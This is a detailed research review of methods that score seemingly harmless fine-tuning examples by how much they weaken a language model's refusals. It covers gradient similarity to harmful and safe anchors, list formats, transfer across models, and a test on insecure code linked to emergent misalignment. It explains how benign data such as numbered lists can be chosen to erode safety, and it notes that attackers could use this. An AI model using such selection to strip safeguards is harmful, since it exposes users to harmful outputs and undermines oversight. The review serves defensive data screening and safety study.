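The original model had a harmfulness score of 1.18 and a usefulness score of 5.40. Training on Pure-Bad raised harmfulness to 3.55 and lowered usefulness to 3.62. Training on 100 random examples did no measurable harm to safety in this test, while training on the selected ones did about as much as Pure-Bad. On Dolly, the selected and harmful data had almost the same effect. These are average ratings and can't be converted into an ASR, but the order of the training sets is the same as on AdvBench.

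The HEx-PHI results suggest that the selected data weakened refusal well beyond requests resembling the harmful anchors. The AdvBench results left this unclear because the anchors came from the illegal-activities category, and most of the AdvBench requests that He and colleagues print also concern crimes, including identity theft and credit-card fraud. HEx-PHI gives equal weight to eleven categories, among them hate speech, adult content, political campaigning and financial advice. If only three categories had reached the worst possible score and the rest had stayed where they started, the average would have been about 2.2, so an average of 3.4 or 3.5 requires a much broader loss of refusal.

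All fine-tuning on these datasets lowered the models' usefulness scores, but the selected examples lowered them less than random ones did. Models trained on the selected examples had stopped refusing but could still answer ordinary questions comparatively well, which rules out the explanation that those examples had merely damaged the models' general abilities.

Guan and colleagues object that nobody would fine-tune a model on only 100 examples, because that is too few to teach it a useful task. They therefore trained the model on the top 100 Dolly examples and then on 2,000 examples from Asclepius, a dataset of clinical questions and answers. The second stage lowered its harmfulness score to 2.13 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and to 1.62 with one of 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.31 for a model trained on the clinical data alone. Later harmless training thus removed much of the damage, especially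 at the higher learning rate, but some remained.

### Selection within a mathematics dataset

Alpaca and Dolly mix many kinds of task, so a score could work on them just by separating those kinds. GSM8K is a harder test because every example is a grade-school word problem. He et al. trained separately on the 100 highest-scoring, 100 random and 100 lowest-scoring problems, then measured ASR on AdvBench and accuracy on 500 GSM8K test questions.

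| Training data | ASR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 18.4 |
| GSM8K, top 100 | 53.4 ± 4.0 | 21.0 ± 2.0 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 41.0 ± 17.5 | 21.0 ± 1.4 |
| GSM8K, bottom 100 | 19.4 ± 16.0 | 19.2 ± 1.7 |

The subsets fall in the predicted order. The top and bottom subsets differ by 34 points, with a standard error of about 7.4, so the score can detect differences in risk among examples of one kind. Its advantage over random selection is much less certain here, at 12.4 points with a standard error of 8. Random GSM8K problems already do about three times as much damage as random Alpaca examples, which leaves less room for the top subset to do more. Hidden-state similarity reversed the order on this dataset, with an ASR of 18.3% for its top subset and 47.3% for its bottom subset.

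He and colleagues conclude that the bottom subset remains helpful while being much less harmful. Their evidence for the lower harm is fairly good, but their evidence for the helpfulness is weak. Training on the bottom subset brought about four more correct answers out of 500, compared with thirteen for the top and random subsets. Both the gain of four and the difference between subsets could be due to chance. Any set of 100 math word problems teaches the model very little mathematics, so a test of this size can't show whether the safest examples are also less instructive.

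### The number of tokens, updates and examples per batch

He and colleagues varied several settings one at a time. They report the results without standard deviations and don't name the dataset, which makes small differences hard to interpret. In these tests, the default settings gave 54.8% for the top subset and 6.5% for the bottom one. That pair matches neither the Alpaca nor the Dolly results in the main experiment, so results from these tests are best compared only with one another.

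Scoring by five response tokens instead of ten lowered the top subset's ASR but hardly changed the bottom subset's, which was 5.8%. The first five tokens apparently still identify safe examples but lose some information about the dangerous ones. The team reports no figures for more than ten tokens, so ten may not be the best choice.

A single pass over the top subset in batches of 20, which is five updates, produced an ASR of 48.8%. Four more passes added six percentage points. Most of the damage therefore happened in the first five updates, when a gradient computed at the original parameters is most accurate. This helps explain why the score works without the later checkpoints that mattered so much when Xia and colleagues selected data for benchmark skills.

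The effect of batch size is harder to explain. As discussed above, small batches may do more damage because they better match the per-example scores, or simply because they produce more updates. The ablation by He and colleagues partly tests these explanations. In a single pass, reducing the batch size from 20 to 10 raised the ASR of the top subset from 48.8% to 55.8%, and that of the bottom subset from 7.3% to 23.5%. If small batches had mainly made the ranking more accurate, the bottom subset should not have become so much more harmful.

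Extra updates would account for that rise, but they don't fit the other results. Five passes in batches of 20 make 25 updates, yet the bottom subset then reached only 6.5%, less than after the ten updates of a single pass in batches of 10. (One table lists the 6.5% with a batch size of 10, but the same figure appears elsewhere for 20, so the label is probably a mistake.) Guan and colleagues trained on 100 Dolly examples chosen by their own score, in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Harm tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20, whereas both explanations predict the most harm at 2. The difference between 7.3% and 23.5% may be partly noise, and the effect of batch size remains unclear.

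### What happens without safe anchors

All the gradient results so far use the bidirectional score. He et al. also ranked Alpaca and Dolly by similarity to the harmful anchors alone, then trained models on the highest- and lowest-ranked examples from each dataset.

| Dataset and score | ASR, top 100 (%) | ASR, bottom 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, unidirectional | 46.6 ± 17.2 | 53.1 ± 10.5 |
| Alpaca, bidirectional | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 3.8 ± 1.3 |
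| Dolly, unidirectional | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 47.9 ± 16.1 |
| Dolly, bidirectional | 53.3 ± 17.4 | 17.5 ± 12.0 |

The top-ranked examples of a useful risk score should do more damage than random ones, and the bottom-ranked examples should do less. On Alpaca, both ends of the unidirectional ranking did far more damage than random examples, which gave 13.0%. On Dolly, the order was reversed. The top subset did slightly less damage than a random one, at 8.2%, and the bottom subset did nearly six times as much. Removing the Dolly examples most similar to harmful ones would therefore have discarded some of the safest data and kept some of the most damaging.

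He and colleagues call this result unexpected and suspect confounding factors that similarity to harmful data doesn't capture. One such factor could be the effect illustrated by the candidate (−0.6, 0.8) in the worked example: training can make refusals less probable without making harmful answers more probable. If the bottom subsets contain many examples like this, the subtraction would move them up the ranking. This is still a conjecture, because He and colleagues don't report the subsets' similarity to the safe anchors.

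Adding the safe anchors completely fixed the ranking on Alpaca but only partly fixed it on Dolly, where the bottom subset still averaged 17.5%, about twice the figure for random examples. With standard deviations of 12.0 and 5.0, that difference may be due to chance, but the experiment gives no reason to think that low-scoring Dolly examples are safer than average. The evidence that high scores identify dangerous examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that low scores identify safe ones. This matters in practice because removing risky data relies on the top of the ranking, while assembling a small safe training set relies on the bottom.

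Ranking methods that don't use gradients also seem to need safe references. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked Alpaca by hidden states for Llama 3. When they used only harmful references, the top subset was less damaging and the bottom subset more damaging than when they used both harmful and safe references.

### How much depends on the choice of anchors?

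Guan and colleagues criticize the method for relying on two curated reference sets, arguing that changing those sets can make the results inconsistent. Li and colleagues describe its signal as noisy. Neither group reports testing alternative anchors for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Guan and colleagues used the supplied ones in their replication. The best evidence comes from He and colleagues themselves, who replaced the ten illegal-activities anchors with ten examples of hate speech. They combined these in turn with the nearly uniform refusals, the more varied ones, and both.

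| Safe anchors used with hate-speech anchors | ASR, top 100 (%) | ASR, bottom 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusals | 34.8 ± 19.8 | 6.7 ± 3.2 |
| Varied refusals | 24.1 ± 18.4 | 6.9 ± 4.9 |
| Both | 40.2 ± 12.2 | 11.1 ± 7.7 |

They don't name the dataset for this test, but it is presumably Alpaca, since they describe elsewhere which Alpaca examples the hate-speech anchors selected. If so, switching the anchors from illegal activities to hate speech lowered the ASR of the top subset from 66.5% to 40.2%, with both kinds of refusal used each time. The drop is more than four times its standard error. Anchors about illegal activities may simply be closer to the AdvBench requests, or this set of ten may have had a more consistent common direction. One set from each category is too few to tell which explanation is right.

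The wording of the refusals mattered too. With varied refusals alone, the top subset's 24.1% is not clearly above the 13.0% for random Alpaca examples, given how widely the runs differed. He and colleagues conclude that using both kinds of refusal makes the ranking more useful and reliable. This seems right for finding dangerous examples, since the combined set gave the highest average and the smallest spread. But it didn't improve the search for safe examples, as the bottom subset was, if anything, more harmful than with either kind alone.

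The largest change came from the number of harmful anchors. In the ablation with a default result of 54.8%, using five anchors instead of ten cut the ASR of the top subset to 17.1%, while the bottom subset stayed at 6.0%. Averaging fewer anchor gradients should add noise. If the parts of the gradients unrelated to harm were independent of one another, the noise in their average would shrink with the square root of the number of anchors, so halving the set would increase it by about 41%. That increase alone seems too small to remove more than three-quarters of the gap between top and bottom. The five anchors may have been an unlucky choice, or the single reported figure may come from an unusual run. He and colleagues say that ten anchors are enough, and their results support this for the ten they used, but a method that nearly fails with five has little margin.

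The criticism is therefore right about the size of the effect, but weaker if it means that different anchors would reverse the ranking. He and colleagues report eleven comparisons of top and bottom subsets for Llama-2-7B-Chat with safe anchors included, across three datasets, two categories of harm and several settings. The top subset did more damage in all eleven, and the smallest gap was 11.1 points, with five anchors. These comparisons share data and sometimes anchors, so they are far from independent, but none showed the reversals seen with harmful anchors alone.

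The experiments don't include repeated draws of anchors from the same category. The five seeds vary the training but keep the anchors fixed, so the standard deviations understate the uncertainty for a developer who assembles a new anchor set. Testing this would take little compute because the candidates' gradients don't depend on the anchors. Each new set would require only the gradients of its few anchors, another round of dot products, and 25 updates on the resulting top subset.

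## What do the high-scoring examples have in common?

He and colleagues found many lists and arithmetic problems among the examples their score ranked highest. With the illegal-activities anchors, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples ask for a list, and many of the others ask for a multi-step process or a choice of several items. With the hate-speech anchors, 32 of the top 100 are mathematics or unit conversions. In Dolly, about half of the top answers start as a list. He and colleagues don't report how common these formats are in the full datasets, so the counts don't show how overrepresented they are among the top-ranked examples.

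The examples look harmless. In the illegal-activities selection, one prompt is a request for five activities to keep children occupied, and the response is a numbered list that includes baking and board games. Two other prompts are requests for an animal that can fly and for the HTML code of a drop-down menu. In the hate-speech selection, the response to a question about the sum of 2 and 6 is "8.", and the response to a request for three planets is "Mercury, Venus, and Earth." The top Dolly examples include numbered instructions for making tea.

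### Does the format do the damage by itself?

To find out, He and colleagues built three training sets without using gradients. They searched Alpaca's instructions for phrases such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate", then drew 100 list examples and 100 mathematics examples at random. For the third set, they randomly chose examples of all kinds and rewrote the responses as lists. The table compares these sets with the random and gradient-selected examples from the earlier experiments.

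| 100 training examples from Alpaca | Harmfulness score | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 13.0 ± 8.6 |
| Random, rewritten as lists | 3.4 | 55.5 ± 5.4 |
| Random list examples | 2.7 | 39.4 ± 7.0 |
| Random mathematics examples | 3.5 | 56.3 ± 10.0 |
| Top 100, illegal-activities anchors | 3.8 | 66.5 ± 5.5 |
| Top 100, hate-speech anchors | 2.7 | 40.2 ± 12.2 |

The rewriting test is the most informative because the instructions and nearly all the words stay the same. In one case, the only change to a short essay on the importance of voting was a "1." in front of its first sentence. Changes of this kind raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 42.5 points, to more than four times its original value. That increase is about four-fifths of the gap between random and gradient-selected examples, so format alone can cause most of the safety loss that selection does.

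The rewritten examples also did more damage than real lists, by 16 points with a standard error of about 4. The number at the start of the response may matter more than the list that follows, since many real lists don't begin with a number. Of the five that He and colleagues print, only one starts with "1.", while three are words separated by commas and one is an ordinary sentence about states in the Midwest. However, not every rewritten response starts with a number either. One about the members of the United Nations kept its original opening, and the numbers appear only when the countries do.

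Format explains only part of the harm from high-scoring examples. The top subset selected with illegal-activities anchors did 27 points more damage than random lists and 11 points more than the rewritten examples, with standard errors of 4.0 and 3.4, even though fewer than half of its examples ask for a list. The score also separated more harmful from less harmful problems within GSM8K, where every example has the same general format.

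The hate-speech anchors give a less favorable result. Their top 100 examples, a third of them mathematics, did 16 points less damage (standard error 7) than mathematics examples found by searching for "Calculate" and "Convert". The keyword search was probably a better way to find damaging data than these anchors.

The result for mathematics is less settled than the one for lists. He and colleagues measured an ASR of 41.0% after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems, but they warn that the harm varies considerably between runs and depends on which questions they draw. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned the same model on GSM8K and measured an ASR of only 3.3%, compared with 1.5% before training. The two teams used different test requests and training settings, which could account for much of the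 difference, but training on mathematics evidently doesn't always break refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, though harmful data caused a larger loss.

### Lists in training and lists in the test

Tests on AdvBench may overstate how much training on harmless lists reduces a model's safety. Many AdvBench prompts are requests for step-by-step instructions, a tutorial or an outline, which a model would naturally answer with a list. Training on lists could therefore have a larger effect on these prompts than on harmful requests in general.

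Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They rephrased 1,000 Alpaca instructions to ask for a list or a poem, generated new responses, and trained a separate model on each version. They then tested the models on 2,134 harmful requests rephrased in the same styles. The ASR rose sharply when the requests matched the style of the training data. But models trained on lists showed the largest overall increase, including on requests in other styles, so matching styles explain only part of the effect.

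Lists did less damage to safety than poems or legal documents in a later experiment by Xiao et al. The experiment used 10,000 examples per style and tested each model on harmful requests in the style it was trained on. The ASR rose by 28 percentage points for lists, 39 for poems and 57 for legal documents. He et al. were unlikely to find the patterns for poems and legal documents by looking through Alpaca's top 100, because the score only ranks examples already in the dataset.

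### How much can a similarity of 0.05 bear?

He and colleagues measured small cosine similarities: 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random data. At 0.05, a gradient is about 87 degrees from the harmful gradient. To first order, a step along such a gradient lowers the loss on harmful responses by a twentieth as much as an equally long step along the harmful gradient.

The differences are still too large to be sampling noise. The averages of five random samples had a standard deviation of only 0.0032. The average for lists is about 28 of these standard deviations above the random average, and the average for GSM8K is about 15 above it. Individual examples must vary much more than sample averages. If each sample contained 100 independent examples, the standard deviation for single examples would be about 0.03, and a typical list would be a little under three standard deviations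 above a typical random example.

Many examples whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to the harmful direction can also, together, push a model a long way along it. Suppose 100 gradients of length one each have a cosine of 0.05 with the harmful direction and otherwise point in unrelated directions. In their average, the harmful component is still 0.05, but the other parts largely cancel and shrink to a length of about 0.1. The average then has a cosine of 0.05/√(0.05² + 0.1²), or about 0.45, with the harmful direction. For a batch of 20, the cosine is about 0.22. Real examples also share features unrelated to harm, so the other parts of their gradients cancel less completely and the true cosines are probably lower.

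The similarity scores are much less useful for predicting how much damage a dataset will do. Lists are five times as similar to harmful data as GSM8K is, yet 100 random examples of each gave almost the same ASR, 39.4% and 41.0%. The sign is misleading too, since random data has a negative similarity but still weakens refusal.

One possible reason is that these figures, like the unidirectional score, don't account for refusals. Testing this would require the similarities to the safe anchors, which He and colleagues don't report for these groups. The values can therefore be used to compare kinds of data, but a value of zero doesn't separate dangerous data from safe data.

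### Why might the first few tokens matter so much?

He and colleagues suggest that the selected data changes how responses begin, for instance from "I'm sorry, but" to "1. The first step is". This would matter a great deal if safety training mainly affected how responses begin, and Qi, Panda and colleagues found good evidence that it does. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful responses fell to 2.1%.

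Conversely, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model produced a harmful response 42.1% of the time. With ten tokens, the rate was 51.5%. They also compared the aligned and base models' next-token probabilities on harmful answers, and found by far the largest differences at the first few positions. Safety training had apparently taught the model to start with a refusal, but had done much less to stop it from continuing a harmful answer once it had begun. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the alignment of current models the same way.

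This suggests how training on harmless lists could make a model less safe. Training on many lists raises the probability of "1" as the first token after many different instructions. Because the same parameters produce the first token for every prompt, the change can carry over to dangerous requests, making "1" more likely and the "I" that would have begun a refusal less likely. Once the response has begun with "1.", the model's safety training does little to stop it. Bare answers such as "8." fit this explanation less well, since "8" isn't a natural way to begin answering a dangerous request. They might still weaken refusal by making the model less likely to begin with a sentence about itself.

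The best evidence for this mechanism comes from an experiment in which Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training objective to strongly resist changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly resist changes to later ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR to 23.4%, compared with 3.2% under the new objective. The score for summary quality fell only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. On a dataset of database queries, the new objective reduced the ASR from 15.4% to 3.2%. The model could learn both tasks while keeping most of its refusals. But neither dataset consisted of high-scoring examples, so the experiment supports the mechanism for harmless data in general and only indirectly for high-scoring examples.

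He and colleagues compute the gradient from only the first ten response tokens, so whatever the top examples share is likely to appear at the start. This makes the openings of the selected examples weaker evidence. The rewriting test avoids this problem because its examples were not selected by gradient score.

### What did gradient filtering remove from Tulu 3?

In an analysis from October 2026, Reddy and colleagues scored a much larger and more varied collection, the 939,343 examples of the public instruction dataset Tulu 3. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe responses. Their score covers the whole response, not just its opening, and uses no safe anchors. They then compared the words in removed and kept examples within each part of the dataset, and measured how often the filter removed examples with particular features.

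In NuminaMath, a part of Tulu 3 in which a model solves math problems by writing and running Python code, the filter removed examples containing a Python error message at 1.71 times that part's usual rate. In one of these examples, the code calls a library that isn't installed, and the response then notes the problem. In PersonaHub, which contains tasks written for invented characters, the filter removed requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the usual rate and calculus problems at about half the usual rate.

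Despite these ratios, the filter probably removed both kinds of example at a lower rate than Tulu 3 examples overall. It removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath and 9.2% of PersonaHub, so the ratios imply that it removed about 14% of the examples with error messages and 16% of the Python tasks, compared with 20% of Tulu 3 as a whole.

The filter did not remove math problems unusually often either. It removed 19.4% of the problems modelled on GSM8K and 17.2% of another set of word problems, both slightly below average. Within these sets, Reddy and colleagues found that it more often removed arithmetic problems that tell a story and take a series of simple operations to solve, such as one about a person's age when a cherry tree will bloom. It more often kept problems that involve defining variables and solving equations, and it removed examples with algebraic manipulation at 0.70 times the usual rate.

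Length doesn't explain the selection. Removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than kept ones in six of the eleven largest parts, but the lengths differed by 5% or less in four others. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the removed examples were 11% longer.

Some of the patterns probably reflect the reference set more than any danger. The filter removed English conversations at 1.46 times the usual rate in WildChat and 1.73 times in the multilingual collection Aya. The unsafe reference responses are also in English, and without safe anchors the score can't discount the shared language. Reddy and colleagues suggest instead that Tulu 3's data may be unusually clean. They call all their patterns suggestive and don't claim that any of these features reduces safety. A direct test would be to remove only the examples with error messages, train a model on the rest, and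 measure its safety.

### Does "direct compliance" fit both sets of findings?

Reddy and colleagues suggest that examples that answer a request immediately may strengthen a general habit of complying. This fits the Alpaca examples about the planets and the sum of 2 and 6, as well as the simple Python tasks in Tulu 3. It also fits a finding in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it would otherwise have refused can lead it to answer harmful ones too.

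*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides further support from a model's internal activations. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but had moved towards those typical of compliance. The model could apparently still recognize harmful requests. The movement towards compliance is less informative, because almost any model that had stopped refusing would show it.

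But several of the removed examples are hard to describe as direct. A failed program followed by a second attempt, for example, is a roundabout answer. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, the filter removed general discussions of software architecture at 1.75 times the usual rate, and responses with runnable code slightly less often than average. It also removed short refusals of harmful requests and kept some longer ones. Since refusing is the opposite of complying, the removed refusals probably scored high because they share a topic with the unsafe responses, which is the kind of error that safe anchors are meant to correct.

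The most serious conflict comes from the Dolly dataset. Zhang and colleagues ranked its examples by how far the responses moved three models' activations towards compliance, and training on the top 1,000 weakened refusal far more than training on the bottom 1,000. The high-risk examples were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, such as a reflective paragraph on parenting. The low-risk ones were mostly classification and questions about a supplied passage, with short answers. One low-risk example asks whether cats have wings, and the response directly says that they don't.

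Directness in the sense of brevity therefore fails as a general explanation. The damaging examples may instead be those that teach the model an opening it could use for almost any request, a narrower version of directness that fits the results better. "1." is such an opening, which would explain why adding it to unrelated responses did so much harm. The answer to a question about a supplied passage usually begins with words from that passage, which would rarely suit other requests. This version still doesn't explain the bare sums in Alpaca or the error messages in Tulu 3. It could be tested on mathematics in the same way as on lists, by rewriting only the first few words of each response and retraining the model.

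## Do the scores hold from one model to another?

Gradients from different models can't be matched directly, because each coordinate corresponds to one parameter and different models have different parameters. But a ranking of examples can still carry over. The 100 Alpaca examples that score highest on Llama-2-7B-Chat are text, so a different model can be trained on them. If they also weaken that model's refusals, this is called transfer. Whether the method still works when someone recomputes the scores on a new model is a separate question.

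Whether the selected data transfers to other models and whether the score works on them are separate questions. If numbered lists weaken refusal in almost any model, data chosen with Llama 2 would transfer widely, even if the score picked out nothing useful when recomputed on a newer model. Or the score might work on every model but select different examples each time, in which case the data would transfer poorly.

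Transfer matters most to people who cannot compute gradients on the model they are training. A customer fine-tuning a closed model could screen the data with a small open one, and an attacker could use the same open model to find the most damaging examples. The owner of a very large model could avoid most of the scoring computation by using a small model instead.

### Training other models on data chosen with Llama-2-7B

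He and colleagues took the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest bidirectional scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained three other models on them: the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the newer Llama-3-8B, and Google's Gemma-7B. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) as in their main experiment.

| Model trained | Random 100, ASR (%) | Top 100 by gradient, ASR (%) | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
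| Llama-2-7B (the scoring model) | 13.0 ± 8.6 | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 53.5 (4.6) |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.8 ± 8.5 | 61.8 ± 4.0 | 33.0 (4.2) |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9 ± 3.4 | 43.3 ± 11.3 | 17.4 (5.3) |
| Gemma-7B | 34.2 ± 8.0 | 48.8 ± 7.5 | 14.6 (4.9) |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones to all three models, and each difference is about three standard errors or more. But the difference is only about a third as large on Llama 3 as on Llama-2-7B, the scoring model, and slightly smaller still on Gemma. It shrank because random examples did more damage to these two models and selected examples did less. On Gemma, the random subset's ASR was 21 points higher than on Llama-2-7B and the selected subset's was 18 points lower, so the two changes contributed about equally. On Llama 3, most of the reduction came from the selected examples doing less damage.

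Within the Llama 2 family, the selected data lost little or none of its effect. The selected Alpaca examples gave Llama-2-13B an ASR of 61.8%, only slightly below the 65.2% from Pure-Bad. The top Dolly examples gave it 64.3%, compared with 19.7% for random ones. The same Dolly examples gave the scoring model only 53.3%, but those runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. He and colleagues report no Pure-Bad results for Llama 3 or Gemma, so it's unclear how close 43.3% and 48.8% come to the damage openly harmful data would do.

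The format of the examples may explain much of the transfer. The Alpaca subset that He and colleagues chose by hidden-state similarity was all lists, while the gradient subset was more varied. On Llama 3, the lists did more damage, with an ASR of 57.0% against 43.3% (standard error 6.6) for the gradient subset. On Gemma, the two subsets did almost equal damage. A list has the same format whichever model is trained on it, but the finer differences that a gradient picks up may be specific to the model that produced it. Training Llama 3 and Gemma on randomly chosen lists would help to separate the effect of the format from that of the selection method.

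The experiment also doesn't show whether low-scoring data stays safe on other models, because He and colleagues tested only the highest-scoring subsets on them. To avoid giving attackers anything new, they also used only models whose unaligned versions were already public. The results therefore don't cover closed models, where transfer would matter most.

### Does the effect reach much larger models?

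Guan and colleagues tested transfer on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they used a different score, which combines an example's self-influence with its response length and needs no anchors. They scored the data with Llama-2-7B-Chat, selected 100 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B on them. All four models became much more harmful than before.

Guan and colleagues compare the trained models only with the original models, not with models trained on random examples. Random harmless data would also have weakened refusal, so this comparison overstates the effect of the selection.

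For Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the researchers also changed the training method. They didn't have enough memory to train every parameter of such large models, so they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³ and ten passes in batches of 10, for 100 updates instead of the usual 25. LoRA normally calls for a higher learning rate than full training, but this one is 40 times the rate they used for Llama-2-7B. The models again lost much of their safety. Under these settings, a 7-billion-parameter model can evidently find harmless examples that make a model ten times its size much less safe, but random examples might have done considerable damage too.

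### Recomputing the score on newer models

Li and colleagues recomputed the bidirectional score separately on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used it as a baseline for their own method, LARF, which compares hidden states at the layer that most affects refusal. For each model, they scored Alpaca and Dolly, then trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the 1,000 lowest-scoring, and 1,000 random ones.

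They tested the trained models on HEx-PHI and two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and DirectHarm4. HarmBench is a general benchmark. DirectHarm4 covers malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, four subjects on which fine-tuned models are especially likely to comply. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the responses. Each cell below gives the ASR in percent for the bottom, random and top subsets, in that order.

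| Model and dataset | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 4.3 / 25.0 / 49.0 | 0.5 / 15.0 / 35.0 | 1.4 / 6.6 / 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 7.8 / 27.5 / 44.5 | 3.0 / 11.0 / 24.5 | 5.2 / 13.1 / 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 2.5 / 22.5 / 11.0 | 3.0 / 18.5 / 12.5 | 0.3 / 9.0 / 3.1 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 37.5 / 55.3 / 74.5 | 18.5 / 39.3 / 75.0 | 14.5 / 31.4 / 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 20.3 / 50.5 / 60.5 | 16.0 / 36.0 / 60.5 | 11.4 / 32.4 / 42.1 |
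| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 37.3 / 54.0 / 67.3 | 29.0 / 51.0 / 50.5 | 14.1 / 29.3 / 40.0 |

The method worked on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, where the top subset did more damage than random data in all twelve comparisons, by 10 to 36 points. It failed on Llama 3.1 with Alpaca, where the top subset did less damage than random data on all three tests. With Dolly on Llama 3.1, the top subset did more damage than random data on two tests and tied with it on HarmBench.

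The low end of the ranking transferred between models better than the high end. The bottom subset reduced safety less than random data did in all 18 comparisons, including those on Llama 3.1. On Llama-2-7B, the high end had been more reliable.

On Alpaca, training on the bottom subset left all three models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Llama 3's ASR on DirectHarm4, for example, fell from 11.3% to 4.3%. One possible reason is that the bottom subsets contained refusals. Qi and colleagues and He and colleagues removed refusals before scoring, but Li and colleagues describe no such step. A refusal would closely match the safe anchors, so it would rank near the bottom and make that subset look unusually safe. If the bottom subsets did contain refusals, their results are weaker evidence about ordinary harmless examples than the figures suggest.

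### What went wrong on Llama 3.1?

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on Alpaca examples from either end of the gradient ranking left the model safer than fine-tuning on a random sample. A random 1,000 comes almost entirely from the middle of the ranking, so the more damaging examples must have been there. LARF did find such examples. Its 1,000 highest-ranked gave an ASR of 49.5% on DirectHarm4, compared with 11.0% for the 1,000 ranked highest by the gradient score. The gradient score's failure is surprising because Llama 3.1 is a close successor to Llama 3, and Li and colleagues found that layer 13 had the most influence on refusal in both models.

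Li and colleagues used 100 harmful anchors, five from each of 20 categories, whereas the original method used ten from one category. This mixture may have made the average gradient noisier. They also selected about 2% of Alpaca instead of 0.2%, so they included lower-ranked examples. They trained with LoRA for three passes in batches of 8, which makes 375 updates instead of 25, so gradients from the start of training were probably less predictive.

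None of these differences can explain the failure alone, because the same anchors and settings worked on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They may have weakened the signal enough for it to disappear on one model but not on the others. Chance may also have played a part. All three test sets measure the same trained model, so their results aren't three independent failures. Li and colleagues averaged the random baseline over three draws but don't report the spread for the selected subsets. Repeating the Llama 3.1 experiment with ten anchors from one category, 100 examples and several training runs would show whether the failure comes from the method or from this version of it.

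Guan and colleagues report a more favorable result on Qwen2-7B, where bidirectional selection gave a harmfulness score of 3.05, compared with 1.63 for random data. This 1.4-point advantage is smaller than the 2.2 to 2.4 points they found on Llama-2-7B, partly because random data was again more harmful. They don't state the dataset, the spread between runs, or whether they computed the selection scores on Qwen2 or reused those from Llama 2. Without that last detail, the result could be evidence either that the selection score works when recomputed on a new model or that data selected using one model is also harmful to another.

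### A test on insecure code

Reddy and colleagues tested whether they could use gradients to link a narrow kind of training data to much broader harm. In 2025, Jan Betley and others had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious advice or express hostility to people in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on similar but secure code doesn't cause it.

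The test used 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. It also used two models that others had already trained on the insecure code, one built from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other from Mistral-Small-24B. Reddy and colleagues asked each model open-ended questions unrelated to code and used the clearly misaligned responses as the harmful anchor set. They scored each code example by its average gradient similarity to these responses and used no safe anchors.

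They used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of code. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Suppose two insecure examples score 0.5 and 0.2, and two secure ones score 0.4 and 0.1. The insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. Below 0.5, the scores rank more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

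| Model that computes the gradients | Its own family's harmful responses | The other family's harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after training on insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, after training on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before that training | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before that training | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The trained Mistral model separated secure from insecure code well, and did almost as well when Reddy and colleagues replaced Mistral's harmful responses with Qwen's. The trained Qwen model separated them only weakly, and its ranking reversed when they used Mistral's responses. The AUC was then 0.247, which means that secure code scored higher in about three out of four pairs of one secure and one insecure example. The gradients clearly contained some information about the difference, but a developer who trusted the ranking would have removed mostly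 secure examples. Safe anchors partly corrected a similar reversal on Dolly, so they would be worth trying here.

The results from before the insecure-code training matter most for prediction, because a developer deciding whether to use a dataset has only the original model. On the original models, the scores barely separated the two kinds of examples. With 6,000 examples of each kind, an AUC of 0.552 is too far from 0.5 to be due to chance, but it is far too weak for sorting data. Mistral's AUC of 0.431 means its scores ranked the examples slightly in the wrong order. The harmful responses also came from the trained models, so a developer would not have had them in advance. In this setting, the method could help trace harm to its source after training, but it could hardly have predicted that harm.

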